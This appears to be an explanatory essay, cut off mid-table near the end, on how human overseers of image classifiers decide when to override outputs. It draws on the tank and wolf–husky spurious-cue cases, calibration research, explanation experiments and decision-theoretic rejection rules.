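# How explanations of machine recognition affect when human overseers should intervene

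## What does a person who oversees a recognition system do?

A recognition system is a computer program that labels images, sounds or other signals. It may mark a brain scan as showing a bleed, or a photograph as showing a dog. Such systems make mistakes, so organisations that use them where mistakes are dangerous often appoint an overseer, who watches the outputs and steps in when one could cause harm. The European Union's AI Act requires this for high-risk uses. Many researchers expect overseers to do the job better if they know which features of the input caused the system to give an output. Engineers have built methods that supply this information, called an explanation, and psychologists have tested whether people who receive explanations step in at the right moments.

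*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) details a typical case from emergency radiology. A patient with a head injury has a CT scan. A program receives the images, the scanner settings and sometimes a few facts about the patient, and searches for bleeding inside the skull. It returns a flag on the radiologist's worklist, a probability score, and often a heatmap, an overlay marking the parts of the image that most influenced the output. The flag moves the scan up the queue. The radiologist then compares the output with the images, the patient's history and any earlier scans, and decides what to report.

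The bright patch under the heatmap may be a calcification, a mineral deposit that looks white on CT much as fresh blood does. In that case, the radiologist overrides the flag and reports no bleed. If the patch is blood, accepting the flag gets the patient to a surgeon sooner. A real bleed that the program fails to flag is harder, because the radiologist has to find it unprompted in a scan that has stayed at the back of the queue.

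### How a classifier learns

The program in this example is a classifier: it assigns each input to one of several classes, here "bleed" or "no bleed". Nobody writes down the rules for telling them apart. Developers collect scans that specialists have already labelled, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, give the standard form of this aim. For n examples, each with an input x and a label y, training searches for the function f with the smallest average loss:

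(1/n) × Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

L is a number that grows as the output gets further from the label. A common choice is −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. With this choice, L is 0.69 for a correct answer with low confidence (p = 0.5) and 0.01 for one with high confidence (p = 0.99).

The formula uses only labels and outputs, not how the classifier arrived at an output. For a picture of a cow in a meadow, it therefore gives the same result for a classifier that recognises cows by their shape and one that recognises them by the grass under their feet, if their outputs are the same. Grass is a spurious cue here, a feature that goes with a class in the collected data but has no reliable connection to it elsewhere. The field's two standard examples, a tank detector and a classifier for wolves and dogs, both involve cues of this kind.

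Training can even favour the spurious cue. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) explain how in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. Once the cue lets the classifier label most examples correctly and confidently, the loss on those examples is almost flat. The algorithm adjusts the classifier in proportion to the slope of the loss, so the adjustments nearly stop, and little remains to push the classifier towards learning the animal's shape. A few examples, such as the cows on beaches, still add to the loss. The classifier can reduce their loss by fitting them individually, which teaches it nothing general about cows.

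### Why the usual test misses the fault

Developers check a classifier with a held-out test, in which they split the collection at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. This test can reveal that a classifier has only memorised its examples, but not that it relies on a spurious cue, because the cue appears with the same label in both parts.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) isolates the problem in a toy example. A small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved elsewhere, because it had learned their locations. At least three rules fitted the training pictures: classify by shape,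 by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules score the same on held-out pictures from the same source, and adding more of those pictures, however many, would not distinguish between them.

The same paper describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but performed surprisingly badly on X-rays from hospitals it had not been trained on. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then guess the diagnosis fairly well from that hospital's pneumonia rate. The move to a new hospital is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it is used on.

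Later work has measured the damage. In tests by Li and colleagues, standard classifiers trained on tissue slides from three hospitals reached 95.2% accuracy on held-out slides but 78.3% on slides from a fourth hospital, probably because hospitals stain and collect samples differently. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the kind of bird, standard classifiers scored 88.8% on the ordinary test and 32.2% on the group of pictures they handled worst. The paper proposes using a generative classifier, which has to model the whole appearance of each class and so cannot rely on the background alone. This raised accuracy to 90.8% on the fourth hospital's slides and 79.4% on the worst group of bird pictures. That group was still 17 points below the average, and an overseer who saw only the average would miss most of this gap.

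### What a confidence score is worth

If the test can miss the fault, an overseer might hope to detect it from the classifier's own score. The last step of a typical classifier turns raw scores for the classes into confidence scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The usual formula, softmax, raises the number e to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Raw scores of 3 for "bleed" and 0 for "no bleed" give "bleed" a confidence score of e³/(e³ + e⁰), or about 0.95.

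A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that 95 out of 100 outputs with a score of 0.95 are correct. Readers naturally interpret scores this way, but the softmax formula does not guarantee calibration. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, 2025) examined a network that tells vehicles from animals and found its scores much too close to 0 and 1. On the correction curve they fitted, a score of 0.99 for "vehicle" corresponds to a real probability of about 0.66. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports a milder and more ordinary case, in which a ten-class image classifier had an average confidence of 0.981 on 1,000 images but was right on 92.4% of them.

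Overconfidence is not inevitable. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that the newest image classifiers of that time were among the best calibrated, and that their calibration worsened less under distribution shift than that of earlier models. The review of earlier findings in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) reports similar results for larger models and larger training datasets, but it also notes that calibration can worsen under shift even where accuracy partly holds up.

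Confidence scores are therefore least trustworthy when an overseer most needs them. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of lecture notes, shows a network trained on handwritten digits that was given pictures of clothing. It should have been unsure about all of them, but it gave answers with very low uncertainty for some. A spurious cue makes the problem worse because the cue itself produces the confidence. For example, a classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows will be confident that it sees a cow in any picture of a meadow.

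### Monitoring and intervention

Gaube and colleagues divide the overseer's work into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means continually checking a system's behaviour and outputs against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. When monitoring reveals a risk, the overseer intervenes by correcting an output, halting a process, escalating a case, or sending the system back for redesign. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar. In the seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues write that overseers need access to the relevant facts, real power over the system and its effects, and intentions that fit the job.

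Both the framework and the earlier paper *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treat monitoring as signal detection, the task of picking out a faint signal against noise. The overseer gathers cues until they provide enough evidence to act. A cue may never reach the overseer, or the overseer may miss or misread it. An explanation is one cue among many. Others include a valid confidence score, a breach of a professional rule, or a sign that the patients differ from those in the training data. Even a perfect explanation doesn't help a radiologist who lacks the time to look at it or the authority to act on it.

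Punzi and colleagues define an overseer's policy as a function that takes the input, the machine's output, the overseer's own expertise and the machine itself, and returns "accept" or "reject". They observe that in many cases the overseer has no access to the machine or ignores it, so the machine is no longer an input to the decision. The person then judges the answer by looking at the scan and drawing on experience. An explanation is meant to give the overseer some of the missing information about the machine.

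### One output or the whole system

An overseer may intervene on a single output or on the system as a whole, and Gaube and colleagues place these in separate layers. Real-time oversight deals with outputs one at a time, as when the radiologist corrects the report on one patient. Its characteristic act is the override, which replaces or rejects an output. Systemic oversight looks at many outputs over weeks or months. In the hospital, senior radiologists and safety teams watch for changes in the rate of alerts, clusters of overrides and incident reports. They can have the system retrained, restrict it to certain patients, or suspend it. Withdrawal means no longer using a system, either for all inputs or for one kind. A further layer, compliance, belongs to regulators and contract officers. One person may work in more than one layer, as when a radiologist overrides a false flag and also reports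 that such flags keep coming.

Overriding an output and withdrawing a system require different evidence. To override an output, the radiologist needs reason to think that it is wrong, and the scan itself may provide that. To withdraw the system, the hospital needs reason to think that it errs too often on some kind of input. One error is weak evidence of that, since good systems err too, and a small sample may not be enough either. Among 20 tissue slides, a classifier with 95.2% accuracy makes about one error on average and one with 78.3% accuracy makes about four, so luck can obscure the difference. The difference is clearer among 1,000 slides, where the expected counts are 48 and 217. Conversely, a pathologist who knows that 217 slides in 1,000 are mislabeled still does not know which labels to override.

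Franck and colleagues designed a running chart for the systemic task. It compares each confidence score with the true answer and adds up the evidence that the scores no longer match the outcomes. When the total crosses a limit, the chart signals that the classifier is no longer calibrated. The method does not require access to the classifier's inner workings, so an organisation can detect some failures without knowing the basis of any output. However, it does require the true answers, which in medicine may arrive late or never, and its signal does not identify the cause. Knowing the basis of an output could in principle reveal a failure sooner. If a radiologist learned from one reliable explanation that a classifier had responded to a hospital's metal token, the radiologist would have reason to doubt its output on every scan with a token before errors accumulated.

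### Four ways a decision can turn out

For any single output, the classifier is right or wrong and the overseer accepts or overrides.

| | Output is right | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer accepts | Correct acceptance | Over-reliance |
| Overseer overrides | Under-reliance | Correct override |

The two terms for error are standard in the research that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews. The paper reserves "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Agreement with the machine is a poor measure of this. Someone who accepted every output on the 1,000 images in *ShiftGuard* would be right 924 times without having overseen anything, and would let through all 76 errors. Overriding every output would catch those errors but also reject the 924 correct outputs.

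The table leaves out what happens after an override. With two classes, rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one, but with ten, an overseer can replace one wrong label with another. The table also treats all errors as equal, but in the head-scan case, accepting a false flag may lead to needless treatment, while accepting a missed bleed may lead to the patient's death.

Not all experiments count these outcomes the same way, so the same behaviour can yield different rates of over-reliance in different studies. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a multi-step design, in which participants typically give their own answer first, then see the machine's and may change their minds. Under the scoring scheme described in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which fits that design, over-reliance covers only participants who began with the right answer and gave it up for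 wrong advice. A participant who was wrong from the start and then agreed with a wrong machine is not counted.

### How reliable machine vision is now

How many errors an overseer has to catch depends on the system. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 general-purpose models that take both text and images. The 544 questions were ones that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and when a model had to answer all four correctly on each of four tries, the same five averaged 86%. The team had kept only questions that some model had already failed, so the scores reflect weak spots more than everyday performance.

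Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Longer reasoning did little to reduce these errors. For one leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the stricter score by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions but by only 3 points on visual ones. The AI model that sorted the failures estimated that the response expressed doubt in only about one in five failed cases.

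One result favours human oversight. People did best on the visual questions in the pool from which the exam was drawn, while the models did worst on the visual questions in the final exam. Across 19 finer categories, people tended to be more accurate where the models were less accurate (a rank correlation of −0.64). The two groups answered different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable, but it suggests that many of the models' errors occur on the kinds of questions people answer well. This helps when the picture shows familiar objects such as coffee mugs, but a head scan takes years of training to read, and the overseer may struggle with the same scans as the machine.

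## What happened in the tank and wolf–dog cases?

Writers usually illustrate spurious cues with one of two stories. In the older one, which probably never happened, an army's tank detector turns out to respond to the weather. In the newer one, a classifier tells wolves from huskies by the snow behind them, a fault the researchers produced on purpose. Writers also use both stories to argue for explanations, since anyone who had known the basis of the outputs could have spotted the fault.

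### The tank story as printed in 1992

The most influential printed version of the tank story comes from *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992), an article on the limits of neural networks by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart. They set the story in the early days of the perceptron, a simple neural network of the late 1950s and 1960s. The army wanted a network to recognise tanks partly hidden behind trees. Researchers photographed a wood without tanks, then the same wood with tanks among the trees, and trained a network to separate the two sets. The network also sorted pictures that the researchers had kept out of training. To make sure, they took more pictures in the same wood, but the network could not tell which ones contained tanks. Eventually someone noticed that the original pictures without tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those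 with tanks on a sunny day. The network had learned to tell whether the wood had shadows. Testing on the held-out pictures had not exposed this because those pictures had the same difference in weather.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus called the story a "legend" and gave no source. Hubert Dreyfus repeated it almost word for word in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, published the same year. As Kaufman (2015) pointed out in *Detecting Tanks*, he dropped the words "the legend of" and presented the story as one of the first applications of neural networks.

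### The search for a source

The writer Gwern Branwen spent years looking for the original event. Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects about two dozen versions of the story, and none can be traced to a report, a named project or a witness to the failure. The versions that cite a source cite only another recent retelling, often the one by Dreyfus.

The versions also contradict one another. The tanks are in sunshine in the 1992 article, but under cloud in a 1998 web page by Neil Fraser and a 2008 retelling by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. In some versions the network separates American tanks from Russian ones, and in one it separates real tanks from plywood cutouts. The date varies between the 1960s, the 1980s and the 1991 Gulf War. Depending on the version, the cue is the colour of the sky, the angle of the shadows before and after lunch, or the blurriness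 of spy photographs. One person remembered hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons instead of a network.

People garble true stories too, so the contradictions alone prove little. They count for more because nobody has found an original record of the events. Kaufman adds that such a project would have employed many people, yet none has come forward to correct the story.

In a 2011 interview, Web of Stories' *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research*, Marvin Minsky, who founded MIT's AI laboratory, said that a perceptron at an American research institution had perfectly separated forest scenes with camouflaged tanks from those without. A few hours later, its makers discovered that they had developed the two rolls of film differently, so one set of pictures was slightly darker. Minsky's version doesn't mention weather. He also named no institution, person or year, although he might seem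 the best candidate for a witness.

In the same interview, Minsky told a second story. A friend in Italy had trained a perceptron to distinguish the sheet music of Bach chorales from that of chorales by conservatory students. Minsky noticed that the pages in one set had a single whole note in a bottom corner, where the other set usually had four quarter notes. The friend checked the data and told him he had guessed right. This is a decades-old memory about an unnamed friend, but it is better evidence of a spurious cue than any version of the tank story, because Minsky took part in the events and his friend checked the suspected cue.

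### A question at a conference

The most likely source of the legend is a remark by Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who ran an imaging company in Los Angeles in the early 1960s. In a 2013 email to Yudkowsky, which Branwen reproduces, Fredkin recalled a talk there about 50 years earlier. The speaker had presented a "random net" trained to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin said that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, so the net might have learned only to tell bright from dim. He did not say that anyone tested this idea.

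Branwen suggests that the talk concerned work by Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall at Philco-Ford, who published a paper in 1964 on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method had worked well enough that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports. The funding then went to a rival optical technique. Neither the paper nor Kanal's recollections mention a failure.

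The group also treated its images in a way that would have defeated a brightness detector. Its 1962 report describes applying a Laplacian, an operation that replaces the brightness of each point with a measure of how far it differs from its surroundings. In the simplest digital form, a pixel of brightness x with neighbours a, b, c and d becomes

4x − (a + b + c + d)

If the whole picture gets brighter by an amount k, the first term and the sum in brackets both grow by 4k, so the result stays the same. According to the report, the operation "eliminates absolute brightness scale".

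This is a stronger objection to Fredkin's suggestion than to the story printed in 1992. Shadows have edges, and a Laplacian preserves edges, so a network could still have told a wood with shadows from one without. Branwen notes, against that possibility, that the lighting in the photographs appears to be similar. It is also uncertain whether this was the project Fredkin heard about, because he remembered a random net that learned by training, whereas Kanal and Randall calculated their weights by statistical methods.

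Other groups worked on the same problem. *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), a contractor's report that the CIA released in 2005, describes a machine that adjusted its weights whenever it misclassified a training image. In one test it correctly identified 88.9% of tank images and 61.4% of backgrounds, whereas the machine in the legend separated the two perfectly. The contractor wondered whether its machine had trained for too long on poor examples, but reported no trouble with brightness.

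Some doubt remains because the Army kept the final reports of at least one such project secret. Branwen replies that half a century is long enough for documents or spin-off papers about a famous failure to surface. On this evidence, someone probably gave a talk about a tank detector, and Fredkin probably asked about brightness. The rest of the story, in which the network failed on new photographs and its makers traced the failure to the weather, is very unlikely.

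The pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals shows that the kind of fault in the story is real. Branwen also cites a 2017 competition to identify species in photographs from fishing boats. An ordinary image network could predict the species from the boat, so it solved the task almost at once on the first set of pictures but failed on the organisers' validation set.

### How the fault comes to light

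In the collected versions of the tank story, the detector's flaw is exposed by new photographs, by a demonstration in front of officers, or by a person who looks at the pictures and has a hunch, but never by an explanation. Fredkin and Minsky both worked from the data alone, without access to a network's internals.

In the 1992 version, new photographs show the researchers that the network doesn't work, which would be reason enough for the army to withdraw it. Someone's remark about the weather then helps them see why, and what to photograph next. An explanation of the network's output could have helped them find the cause. It might also have revealed the failure without the new photographs, if someone had looked at the explanation before those photographs were taken. The story provides no evidence that people would have read it correctly.

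### The argument behind the story

Dreyfus and Dreyfus told the story to illustrate an argument that does not depend on the story being true. Everyone agrees that a useful network must generalise, which means giving new inputs of the same type the same output. But the training examples do not settle what counts as the same type. The sequence 1, 2, 4 can continue with 8, if each number is double the last, or with 7, if the steps grow by one. In intelligence tests, most people agree on an answer because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable. Dreyfus and Dreyfus argue that when a network gives a surprising answer, one can say that it has failed to generalise or, equally well, that it was using a different definition of the type all along.

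They doubted that more examples would help. A network has so many adjustable numbers that even tens of thousands of cases do not determine them all. Two networks can therefore agree on every training case and disagree completely on new ones, so there is little reason to trust either. They concluded that a network "must share size, architecture, initial connections, configuration and socialization" with the human brain in order to generalise as people do. They thought isolated domains such as chess, where human needs and upbringing matter little, might be an exception.

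The premise has held up well. The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on stars and moons, for example, picked a rule that no person would have chosen. The conclusion goes much further than the premise. To generalise well on a task, a network has to prefer rules that work outside the collection, and engineers can encourage that without copying a brain. Branwen describes several ways of doing so:

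- Engineers often standardise the pixel values of each picture before training, which tends to remove overall brightness.
- They train on altered copies of each picture, brighter, darker, shifted or flipped, and keep the label the same. A classifier that relied on brightness would then get many training examples wrong.
- They use convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture and so favour edges and local shapes over global averages.
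- They start from a network already trained on a million or more pictures in a thousand classes. These pictures come from many cameras and places, so few cheap tricks work for all of the classes.

Branwen also cites a 2017 test of a standard network of this kind, which Henderson and Rothe ran with the tank story in mind. Covering the sky in a picture of a tank did not affect the network's answer, but covering the treads did.

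Results on new collections are more mixed, but they do not show the complete disagreement that was predicted. Torralba and Efros, whose 2011 study Branwen quotes, trained an older type of classifier to recognise cars in one collection and tested it on another. Its score fell from 57% to 36%, but it still recognised many cars. Later studies of convolutional networks found smaller drops, and the networks that scored better on the original test usually also scored better on the new one.

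This reply does not answer the whole argument. An engineer who trains a network on brightened and darkened copies of pictures has already judged that brightness does not matter, so the training data reflect a human sense of relevance. Such measures protect only against cues that somebody thought of. Large and varied collections protect against more cues, but the bird classifiers tested by Li and colleagues still got most pictures wrong in the group they handled worst. A defender of the argument could add that today's general-purpose models learn from vast amounts of human writing, which may count as a kind of socialisation. Yet these models have neither the size nor the architecture of a brain, and the best of them did well on the everyday questions in the exam by Kelly and colleagues. The argument therefore looks mistaken in demanding a brain-like network, though its warning that a network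 may be following a different rule remains sound.

Such a difference can stay hidden from an overseer until the network receives an input for which its rule and the intended rule give different answers.

### A classifier made bad on purpose

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) built a classifier whose rule they knew, to test whether people would notice such a difference. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They ran them through the early part of a ready-made image network and fitted a simple statistical model to the resulting features. On 60 other pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

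Ribeiro and colleagues state that they intentionally trained a bad wolf–dog classifier, which relied on snow, to find out whether people could detect the problem. Many retellings describe it as an accident, in which researchers tried to recognise wolves and discovered too late that they had built a snow detector. Branwen quotes one such retelling, a 2017 article by Evgeniy Nikolaychuk, which says the network "learned incorrectly".

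The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten pictures with the classifier's outputs and no explanations. The classifier got eight right, but it labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky on snow "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, a method that produces heatmaps for images, and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers independently and decided by majority vote whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible feature.

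| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The rise in the second row is large. The researchers also knew which answer was correct because they had built the fault themselves, an advantage that many later experiments lack.

The study had no control group that looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, so it is harder to tell whether the explanations caused the change. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway, particularly after being asked how the algorithm worked, and 12 had already noticed it on the first. The two misclassified pictures were a strong hint, because each showed one animal against the background typical of the other.

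The fall in trust also may not show that the students understood the fault, because they judged only one classifier, a bad one. They could have given the same answers if the explanations had just made them warier of every classifier. The experiment needed a sound classifier as well, to test whether students still trusted it after seeing explanations. Besides, 17 students distrusted the classifier before they saw any explanation, perhaps because it had made two mistakes in ten.

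The students' decision also differed from that of a radiologist with a single scan. They judged whether the classifier would work in general, which bears on whether to withdraw it. Nobody asked them which outputs to override, and the explanations would have been a poor guide for doing so. If the ten pictures showed five animals of each kind, the classifier answered "wolf" five times and was right four times. Heatmaps would have shown it relying on snow in all five cases. An overseer who rejected every "wolf" output for that reason would have corrected one error and introduced four, and would have done better by looking at the animal in each picture.

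Ribeiro and colleagues used simulated users to test whether explanations help in judging individual outputs. In a set of product reviews, they declared a random quarter of the words untrustworthy. An output counted as untrustworthy if removing those words would change it. Simulated users with LIME identified such outputs better than those with three simpler methods. The test measured whether an output depended on untrustworthy features, but such an output can still be correct, as four of the five "wolf" outputs were.

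### Choosing between two text classifiers

The same paper contains a stronger experiment that retellings usually leave out. The task was to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups. The posts contain many spurious cues. The word "Posting", which comes from the message header, appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. Names of frequent contributors also reveal the class.

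Ribeiro and colleagues trained one classifier on the original posts and another on a version from which they had removed many of these cues by hand. They then tested both on a new collection of 819 web pages about each subject, where guessing would score 50%.

| Classifier trained on | Held-out posts | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

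A developer who relied on the held-out test would choose the worse of the two classifiers, which does little better than guessing on new pages.

The researchers recruited people online who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each person saw up to six documents, with the most important words for each classifier shown side by side, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The team tried two explanation methods and two ways of selecting the documents, with 100 people for each combination. People were good at picking the better classifier in all four combinations. They did best with LIME and with documents selected to cover many of the important words without repetition.

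People had to choose between two imperfect classifiers, so distrusting both would not have helped them pick the better one. The result is therefore better evidence of discernment than the fall in trust among the 27 students. The experiment also lacked a group that saw the documents without explanations, so it does not show how much the highlighted words added. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier study of the same collection in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes and did not notice the problem, which suggests that the documents alone would not have been enough. Testing both classifiers on the new web pages would also have identified the better one, but that requires labelled pages from outside the original collection, which developers often lack.

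In a follow-up, people without training in machine learning improved the worse classifier. Ten of them each marked words that seemed irrelevant to the subject, and the researchers retrained a separate classifier for each person with those words removed. Five new people then did the same for each of the ten classifiers, and five more for each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers after three rounds. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although none of the participants knew that those pages existed. Each chain of three people took just under 11 minutes in total.

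Highlighting has an advantage in text, because anyone can see that a highlighted word such as "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. A highlighted patch of an image may need more interpretation.

### The husky task with control groups

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues repeated the husky task with the controls that the original lacked. They again biased a classifier towards the background, but asked participants to predict its answers rather than say whether they trusted it. The researchers reasoned that a person who has understood a rule can apply it to new cases.

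In each of three rounds, participants saw five pictures with the classifier's outputs and then predicted its outputs for seven new pictures. During the learning phase, six groups saw heatmaps, with a different method used for each group, and a seventh saw no explanations. An eighth group saw maps of the visually conspicuous parts of each picture, computed without reference to the classifier. Comparison with this group shows whether colourful overlays help merely by making people pay more attention. Nobody saw a map while making predictions. The classifier was wrong on half of the pictures, so participants who simply named the animal would do no better than chance.

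Colin and colleagues ran the same experiment on two other tasks. One was to tell apart leaves from two plant families, which laypeople cannot do by shape. The other was to tell apart kit foxes and red foxes, which a standard image network often confuses. About 240 people completed each task. The table shows the share of the classifier's outputs that participants predicted correctly, averaged over the three tests.

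| Task | No explanation | Uninformative map | Best heatmap method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% (Grad-CAM) |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 85.0% (SmoothGrad) |
| Foxes | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% (Saliency) |

The husky result supports the original finding. People who saw informative heatmaps learned the classifier's rule better than people who saw the same pictures without them, and uninformative heatmaps did not help. Only three of the six methods tested, Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad, beat the group without explanations by a statistically reliable margin. LIME was not among the six, so the result confirms the general effect but not LIME's performance.

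The ranking changed with the task. Saliency was one of the two least helpful methods for huskies but among the best for leaves, where Grad-CAM no longer had a reliable advantage. No method helped on the foxes. This is discouraging for oversight, because Colin and colleagues had chosen the foxes to represent the failures of an ordinary network that nobody had deliberately biased.

Of the three factors examined, the best predictor of how much the heatmaps helped people was how similar the marked regions looked in the two classes. The more alike they looked, the less the heatmaps helped. Standard faithfulness scores, which measure how far the classifier's confidence drops when the marked pixels are removed, did not predict which methods helped, and the visual complexity of the maps did not explain the failure on foxes.

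In their interpretation, a heatmap shows where the classifier found its evidence but not what that evidence was. In the husky task, the location is enough to identify the evidence, because anyone who sees the background marked can see that it is snow. Both kinds of fox have ears, however, and a heatmap that marks an ear doesn't show whether the classifier responded to its length, outline or colour. The comparison covers just three tasks, so this interpretation is only a plausible hypothesis. It suggests that the wolf–dog case became famous partly because its spurious cue was unusually easy to see and name.

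## When is it right to override, and what is knowing the basis worth?

An overseer who learns that a classifier relies on snow still has to decide whether to override its next output. That depends on how likely the output is to be wrong, how likely the overseer is to do better, and the downsides of an error and of an intervention. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, combines these quantities in a simple rule, which also gives a way to calculate what knowing the basis is worth.

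### The override rule

Let p be the chance that the output is wrong and L the loss from an error. An overseer who accepts the output can expect a loss of pL. An overseer who overrides it puts another label in its place, which has its own chance q of being wrong, and pays a cost k in time and delay. The expected loss is then qL + k. Overriding is right when it has the smaller expected loss, that is, when

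(p − q)L > k

Dividing by L shows that the overseer should override when p exceeds the threshold q + k/L. Suppose a radiologist misreads 5% of scans, and the burden of a careful second reading is a hundredth of the harm from an error. The radiologist should then override outputs that have more than a 6% chance of being wrong. Higher stakes make k/L smaller but never bring the threshold below q, so an overseer who makes more mistakes than the machine on some kind of input should leave those outputs alone, however serious the errors are.

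That last conclusion holds only if all errors are equally bad, and in the head-scan case a missed bleed is far worse than a false alarm. Suppose it is 100 times as bad, and a "no bleed" output has a 2% chance of being wrong. Accepting the output then has an expected loss equal to 2 false alarms. Treating the scan as a bleed has an expected loss of 0.98 false alarms, plus whatever loss intervening itself adds. If that addition is small, the radiologist should override the output even though it is 98% likely to be right.

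An override can be the right decision even if the output later proves correct. Similarly, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) point out in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that taking an umbrella because of the forecast is not necessarily a bad decision if it doesn't rain. They argue that experiments should compare people's choices with the best choice those people could have made with the information they had. Of 39 studies that reported flaws in people's decisions with AI, only 10 gave participants enough information to work out that best choice.

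### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, had already studied the problem from the machine's side, describing the best rule for a recognition system that may decline to classify an input. If an error carries a loss of 1 and declining a loss of r, the system should decline when the most probable class has a probability of 1 − r or less. With two classes and r = 0.2, it answers only when one class is more than 80% probable. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the decision is the same whether that probability is 88% or 96%. Similarly, an overseer needs to know only which side of the threshold p is on, not its exact value.

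The chance of an error, p, is 1 minus the probability of the chosen class, so Chow's system declines when p is at least r. This matches the override rule with r = q + k/L, except when p exactly equals the threshold. The threshold r covers the errors made by the person who takes over and the price of that person's time. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a version of Chow's rule in which r can vary from case to case. Fog in a photograph raises p, but if it raises q just as much, it adds no reason to hand the photograph to a person.

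Chow's rule is optimal if it uses the true probabilities. In practice, engineers use the classifier's confidence scores, which can be wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the scores are wrong, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A 2020 paper, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that declining to classify the cases with the lowest confidence scores raised average accuracy but could widen the gaps between groups, especially where the classifier relied on a spurious cue.

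Later work found that the method also works less well under distribution shift. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested it on tissue slides from a new hospital, among other cases, and found that declining the least confident cases no longer separated easy inputs from hard ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports similar results for models that interpret images of the Earth's surface. As the shift became more severe, the accuracy gained by setting aside the least confident 10% of outputs fell to zero, and for the most overconfident models, setting them aside lowered accuracy. An overseer at a new site therefore needs another way to estimate p, and knowing the basis may provide one.

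### The snow classifier at two sites

A hypothetical classifier answers "wolf" whenever a photograph contains snow and "husky" otherwise. At both the site where developers built it and a new site, wolves and huskies are equally common in the photographs, but the snow is distributed differently between the two sites.

| | Original site | New site |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf photographs with snow | 95% | 90% |
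| Husky photographs with snow | 5% | 60% |
| "Wolf" outputs that are wrong | 5% | 40% |
| "Husky" outputs that are wrong | 5% | 20% |

The last two rows follow from the first two. Among 1,000 photographs at the new site, 450 of the 500 wolves and 300 of the 500 huskies have snow. The classifier therefore labels 750 photographs "wolf", and 300 of those labels (40%) are wrong. It labels the other 250 "husky", and 50 of those (20%) are actually wolves.

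Suppose the overseer can label an animal by looking at it and is wrong 15% of the time (q = 0.15). The loss from intervening is a tenth of the loss from an error (k = 0.1L). The threshold is then 0.15 + 0.1, or 0.25. The overseer should override "wolf", where p is 0.40, and leave "husky", where p is 0.20. The table compares this policy with the alternatives, with losses in units of L.

| Policy for 1,000 photographs | Expected errors | Cost of intervening | Total |
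|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 350 | 0 | 350 |
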